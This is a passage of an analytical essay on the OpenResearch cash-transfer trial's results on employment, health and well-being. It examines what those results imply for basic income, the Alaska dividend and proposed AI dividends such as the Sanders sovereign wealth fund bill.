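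There was some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, both for individuals and for society. Some became more supportive of requiring work in exchange for government help. Recipients held these views while working less than the control group, so their lower employment probably doesn't reflect a loss of belief in work.

### The dispute over what counts as success

Axios' *How extra cash changes lives* (2024) said the study's first results were unlikely to change anyone's mind. Supporters and skeptics mostly accept the same numbers but disagree about what the money was supposed to achieve. Vivalt and colleagues write that their results support both sides.

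Supporters want cash to relieve poverty and give people more choice. Recipients in the study moved more often, but the researchers found little sign that their homes or neighborhoods were better. Recipients were also more likely to say that they would only take interesting or meaningful work, but that result isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and their jobs were no better. Fortune's *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted* (2024), a defense of the program, therefore overstates the results when it credits recipients with moving to better housing and pursuing jobs that they found interesting or meaningful. The same article accuses skeptics of having "contorted" the data.

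The case for poverty relief is stronger. Even with lower earnings, recipients' households had about $8,200 a year more than the control group's, and they spent much of the extra money on food, rent and transport. The program clearly raised their standard of living while it lasted, but the improvement in food security faded before the payments ended.

Skeptics judge the program by the lasting benefits that advocates had promised. Milbank Memorial Fund's *Money for Nothing* describes the argument that a basic income would remove a major source of "allostatic load," the physical wear caused by long-term stress, and calls the trial's results "sobering." A blood marker of inflammation linked to chronic stress did not improve. Experts Miller and colleagues surveyed in advance had also expected larger effects on self-reported health, exercise and medical care than the trial produced.

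Miller and colleagues conclude that cash is unlikely to narrow health gaps between richer and poorer adults within three years. To improve health, they would prefer to expand insurance, cut the cost of prescription drugs or help people see a doctor. They add that cash may still bring large benefits by letting people buy what they value most. Route Fifty's *Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health* (2024) made a broader claim, reporting that "cash handouts don't result in better health." The trial can't support such a general claim, because it tested young adults over three years. Miller and colleagues also cite a study by Gelber and colleagues in which people on disability benefits who received higher payments were less likely to die.

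*Would a universal basic income (UBI) work?* praises the trial's design but argues that, from a private donor's perspective, the fall in household income cancels out a third of the gain. The revised figure is closer to 28%, and recipients got time off in return.

Vivalt and colleagues think the main benefit of such a program would be greater choice, along with extra spending. But almost any use of the money would count as a success by this standard, since recipients chose it. Recipients' ratings of their own lives are a more independent check, and by the end these were no higher than the control group's. Supporters can reply that people judge their lives against what they are used to, so a real improvement may stop showing up in the ratings. Whether someone thinks the program succeeded for adults depends largely on which measure they trust more.

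The findings on children could still change. Krause and colleagues cite research by Barr and colleagues, who found that infants whose families received larger tax refunds in their first year did better in school and earned more as adults. A three-year trial couldn't detect effects like these. The researchers asked participants for permission to follow their administrative records for 30 years, so they may see whether benefits appear later.

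## What the results say about a basic income in an economy changed by AI

People draw two opposite lessons from the trial for an economy in which AI does much of the work. Supporters of basic income conclude that cash would be a workable way to support people who lose their jobs. Mureithi (2026) argues that the results challenge "simplistic claims" that unconditional payments make people unwilling to work. Mureithi wrote the article, *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, for the Basic Income Earth Network, an international association that promotes basic income.

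Skeptics conclude that cash would not replace what work provides. They can point out that recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure, found no better jobs and were no more satisfied with their lives by the end of the study. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *Money for Nothing* makes a related case about health. Mureithi accepts part of this argument, writing that cash alone "cannot resolve every structural problem."

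Neither conclusion follows directly from the trial. Unlike the trial's payments, a basic income for an AI economy might replace wages, reach everyone, last for life and require new taxes. Each of these differences could change the results.

### Replacing wages instead of adding to them

Recipients got the money on top of any wages, in a job market that was recovering from the pandemic. Sara Kimberlin of the Stanford Center on Poverty and Inequality stressed this unusual setting in Scientific American's *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here’s How People Spend It*. A worker displaced by AI would get the money in place of wages. A 40-hour job at the control group's average wage of $17.26 an hour pays about $35,900 a year. The study's $12,000 a year would replace a third of that, or 15% of an $80,000 salary.

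People in that position would probably choose to cut back on work less than the recipients did. They would need the money more, and the poorest participants in the trial reduced their earnings least. But their choices would matter less, because how many of them worked would depend on the number of job openings.

The trial offers some support for the idea that a basic income could cushion job losses. About four in ten participants had no job at the start, and stress and food security improved most clearly in the first year, when the pandemic was still disrupting work. But recipients did not build up savings, so the payments would have been little help to anyone who lost a job after they ended, and a basic income would have to be in place when layoffs came.

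The trial provides much less evidence about life without a job. Most recipients who worked an hour or two less a week kept their jobs, coworkers and routines. A worker who is laid off loses all 40 hours at once, whether or not they want the free time. Vivalt and colleagues infer from recipients' choices that free time quickly becomes more valuable than extra earnings as income rises, but they limit this to "the kind of work available to our sample." The finding also covers only the first few free hours, and the thirtieth may be worth much less.

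Even the recipients who stopped working can't settle the question. An employment gap of 4.1 points means about 41 more people without a job among 1,000 recipients, and the researchers can't identify them, because some recipients would have been out of work anyway. Suppose that lacking a job lowered these 41 people's life satisfaction by half a standard deviation, which would be a large drop. The average for all recipients would fall by only

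0.041 × 0.5 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations,

which is too little for a trial of this size to detect. The fading of the early gains in well-being is therefore not evidence that life without work is empty. Nor does the lack of measurable harm show that people would be content without jobs.

### Paying everyone, and the evidence from Alaska

A universal payment would have general equilibrium effects, meaning changes in wages, prices and taxes that appear only when everyone in an economy gets the money. Vivalt and colleagues leave these effects to future research. The effects could add to the payment's benefits or reduce them. Extra spending would create jobs in shops and restaurants, and if many people worked less, employers might raise wages to attract them back. Landlords might raise rents where housing is scarce, which would reduce the benefit.

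The best American evidence comes from Alaska. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before the dividend began. They found no effect on overall employment and a 1.8-percentage-point rise in the share of people working part time. They suggest the dividend may have led some people to work less while residents' spending created jobs, especially in local services. An earlier study by Feinberg and Kuehn, though, found some reduction in hours.

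Supporters often cite the dividend. Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, summarizes an article that uses it to challenge the assumption that unconditional payments discourage work. But the dividend is too small to support this for a full basic income. It was $1,606 in 2019, about 13% of what recipients in the trial got in a year. Scaled down in proportion, the trial's drop in employment would be

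4.1 × (1,606 ÷ 11,400) ≈ 0.6 percentage points.

A comparison between states could easily miss a change that small, so the Alaskan results are compatible with the trial's. The Alaskan results are good evidence that a small universal dividend does not visibly reduce employment.

Payments in rural Malawi are much larger relative to local incomes. GiveDirectly, a charity, is paying about $700 each to as many as 230,000 adults there, roughly a year of economic output per person. Dennis Egger, an Oxford economist who has studied the charity's programs, finds that each dollar generates about $2.50 in local activity over 30 months, with only marginal price increases (reported in Santens 2026, *ITSA Newsletter*). That money comes from donors abroad, whereas American taxpayers would have to fund most of an American program, and some of them would spend less as a result.

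The boost to spending could be stronger if AI had already destroyed many jobs. The futurist Martin Ford, whom Mureithi cites, argues that if jobs no longer give consumers money to spend, the economy will need another way to sustain demand. A universal payment might then keep some businesses open and save jobs. Neither Alaska nor the trial tests this, because most people in both still lived on wages.

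### A longer payment to a wider group

A permanent payment would probably reduce work more than the three-year payments did. The employment gap widened over most of the trial, and recipients took more steps to find work as the payments neared their end.

People may respond to a permanent basic income much as recipients responded to the study's temporary payments, because recipients spent the money as it arrived instead of spreading it over a lifetime. But some decisions, such as leaving a profession for good, make sense only if the money will continue.

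Most American adults are older or better off than the participants were, and the evidence on how this would change the results is mixed. Participants above the poverty line gave up more earnings than those below it, which suggests that a universal payment would reduce earnings more per dollar than the study's payments did. But participants aged 30 and over changed their work very little, and recipients with a bachelor's degree earned slightly more in wages than similar people in the control group, though chance could explain that. Nobody was over 40 when they enrolled, so the trial provides no evidence about people close to retirement, many of whom could stop working early with an extra $12,000 a year.

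### The cost and who would pay it

Donors paid for the trial, so nobody had to work under higher taxes to fund it. A national program would be far too large for that. The Census Bureau estimated that the United States had about 267 million adults in mid-2024. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost

267 million × $12,000 ≈ $3.2 trillion a year.

The gross cost equals about 60% of the roughly $5.2 trillion in revenue that the federal government collected in fiscal year 2025. The net cost would be lower, because the payment could replace some existing benefits and many people would pay back their $12,000 in higher taxes. Those people would add nothing to the net cost, but a higher tax rate could still discourage them from working.

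The trial measured only the income effect, while a wage tax to fund a basic income would also reduce the reward for each hour of work. This difference is the one most likely to make the trial's results look too favorable. The study's estimate of lost tax revenue, 4 cents for each dollar transferred, would also be too low for a universal payment, because better-paid workers face higher tax rates.

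Vivalt and colleagues note, however, that the income effects of redistribution would not cancel out, because people with lower incomes respond less. Taking a dollar from a richer person may raise that person's earnings by more than giving it to a poorer person lowers theirs. Total earnings could therefore rise if the tax left the reward for working unchanged. But income taxes change that reward, so this effect can offset only part of the damage.

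AI could also shrink government revenue, most of which now comes from individual income and payroll taxes that depend heavily on wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe two stages of change. First, when people earn little from work, consumption taxes would become the main source of revenue. Later, in an economy centered on AI that can outperform humans at most valuable work, capital taxes would take over that role. If the government waited until jobs disappeared to change its tax system, its costs could therefore peak just as its main source of revenue shrank.

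### Whether a drop in work would still be a cost

The drop in work is the main economic drawback of the payments today, but AI could make it matter less or more. If employers need fewer workers, a recipient who gives up a job leaves an opening for someone else who wants it, so total employment and output would fall by less than the trial's individual results suggest. Slower job searches would also do less harm if there were few jobs to find.

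If AI increased the demand for human work, each hour that people stopped working would hold up more production. For example, AI might design new medicines much faster while hospitals still needed people to run the trials and care for patients. If pay doubled, the same 1.3-hour reduction in weekly work would lower earnings by twice as much. Higher wages would persuade some people to work more, but might not persuade those living comfortably on the payment.

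Early data don't show which of these is more likely. Mureithi cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that attributed 87,000 US job cuts to AI between January and May 2026. That is a small share of all layoffs, since US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. But the count leaves out jobs that employers would once have created and now don't.

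### Altman's move from cash to ownership

Altman began to consider alternatives to fixed cash payments before the trial's results came out. When he proposed the study in 2016, he expected some form of national basic income. In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, written a few months after the payments began, he proposed taxing large companies and private land at 2.5% of their value each year. The companies would pay in shares, and every adult citizen would receive money and stock each year.

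In May 2024, two months before the study's first results came out, Sam Altman suggested on a podcast that the future might look more like "universal basic compute." TechSpot reported that everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future OpenAI model, which they could use, resell or donate. He still thought that people given money "would make good decisions."

Altman's doubts about cash later became more explicit. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Theo Von, quoted in Rajan's *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (2026), he said he used to be excited about basic income but would now prefer "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates." On April 30, 2026, he told The Atlantic's chief executive that he believed in universal basic income less than he once had, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He still considered fixed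 payments useful, but wanted people to share in the gains as AI upset the balance between labor and capital.

He does not cite the trial's results in these remarks. His stated reasons are that ownership grows in value and lets people feel they are taking part. He chaired OpenResearch and may have known early findings, but the order of events makes it unlikely that the trial caused the change.

Other technology leaders disagree about the form of payment. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income," paid by the federal government. In an essay quoted in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that long-term income support would probably be necessary if AI permanently lowered the demand for labor. He suggested funding a universal basic income with taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains,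 and mentioned universal capital accounts as another option.

The argument for ownership is partly about power. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares proposals by how much control they give citizens over the assets that produce income. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all human work. With a basic income, people depend on the state to keep paying them even when their labor is worth little. Shareholder votes belong to the state under a public fund and to citizens if they hold the shares themselves. The paper also gives the main objection, which is that rich countries have long supported retired and disabled people whose labor has little market value.

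People could use a cash payment to buy shares themselves, but Trammell and Ho note that many might save too little. In the trial, recipients' net worth did not rise, which supports that worry, at least for young adults on low incomes. Yet they had pressing uses for the money, and shares they couldn't sell would not have paid for food or rent. For people in their position, there is a stronger case for providing shares in addition to cash than instead of it.

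### AI dividends proposed in 2026

Several proposals from 2026 would create an AI dividend, a payment to the public funded from the gains of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious American one in June. Roll Call reported that his bill would impose a one-time tax requiring any AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales to give half of its stock to a public fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual payout would provide over $1,000 a year for everyone in the country. Santens describes a smaller but more immediate plan that Taiwan's president announced in August.

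| | OpenResearch trial | Sanders bill | Taiwan's proposed 2027 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount per person | $12,000 a year for three years | About $1,000 a year at first | About $314, once |
| Who gets it | 1,000 lower-income adults | Everyone in the United States | Every resident |
| Source of the money | Donations | Dividends on AI companies' stock | Higher public revenue, mostly due to the chipmaker TSMC |

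These payments are much closer to Alaska's dividend than to the trial. At the trial's rate of 16 cents of lost earnings per dollar, $1,000 a year would lower a person's earnings by about $160. The concern that people would work much less is therefore a weak objection to the Sanders dividend, but a displaced worker couldn't live on it. A family of four would get about $4,000 a year, a third of what one recipient in the trial got. The fund would need about $64 trillion, nine times the $7 trillion in the bill's estimate, to pay every American adult $1,000 a month from a 5% payout.

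Even the smaller payment is uncertain. The fund couldn't sell its stock, so the money would have to come from company dividends, and Roll Call reported that Sanders acknowledged many AI firms are not profitable. Large American companies together pay out less than 2% of their market value in dividends each year. The bill would also let Congress spend the money on housing, education and health care, which would leave less for checks. Fortune (2026) notes that Texas and New Mexico have used their own funds mainly for education.

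The companies' offers are smaller still. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the federal government 5% of its shares. According to Gooya News' *دنیای بدون شغل؟* (2026), the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. That is roughly $125 per American, and a 5% return on it would pay each person about $6 a year.

In October, Anthropic announced a public benefit fund with 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, and Musk promised every American child one share of SpaceX. Diamandis (2026), in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, calculates that the two gifts are worth about two days of the country's paychecks. Their value could grow with the companies, but they are now far too small to replace wages.

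OpenResearch's current projects include RISE, which uses cash payments to study economic stability in rural communities. OpenResearch is also starting research on whether access to AI tools, combined with education, can narrow social divides. That is closer to Altman's idea of sharing computing power than to a basic income. None of the current projects it lists tests cash payments for people who have lost their jobs to AI.
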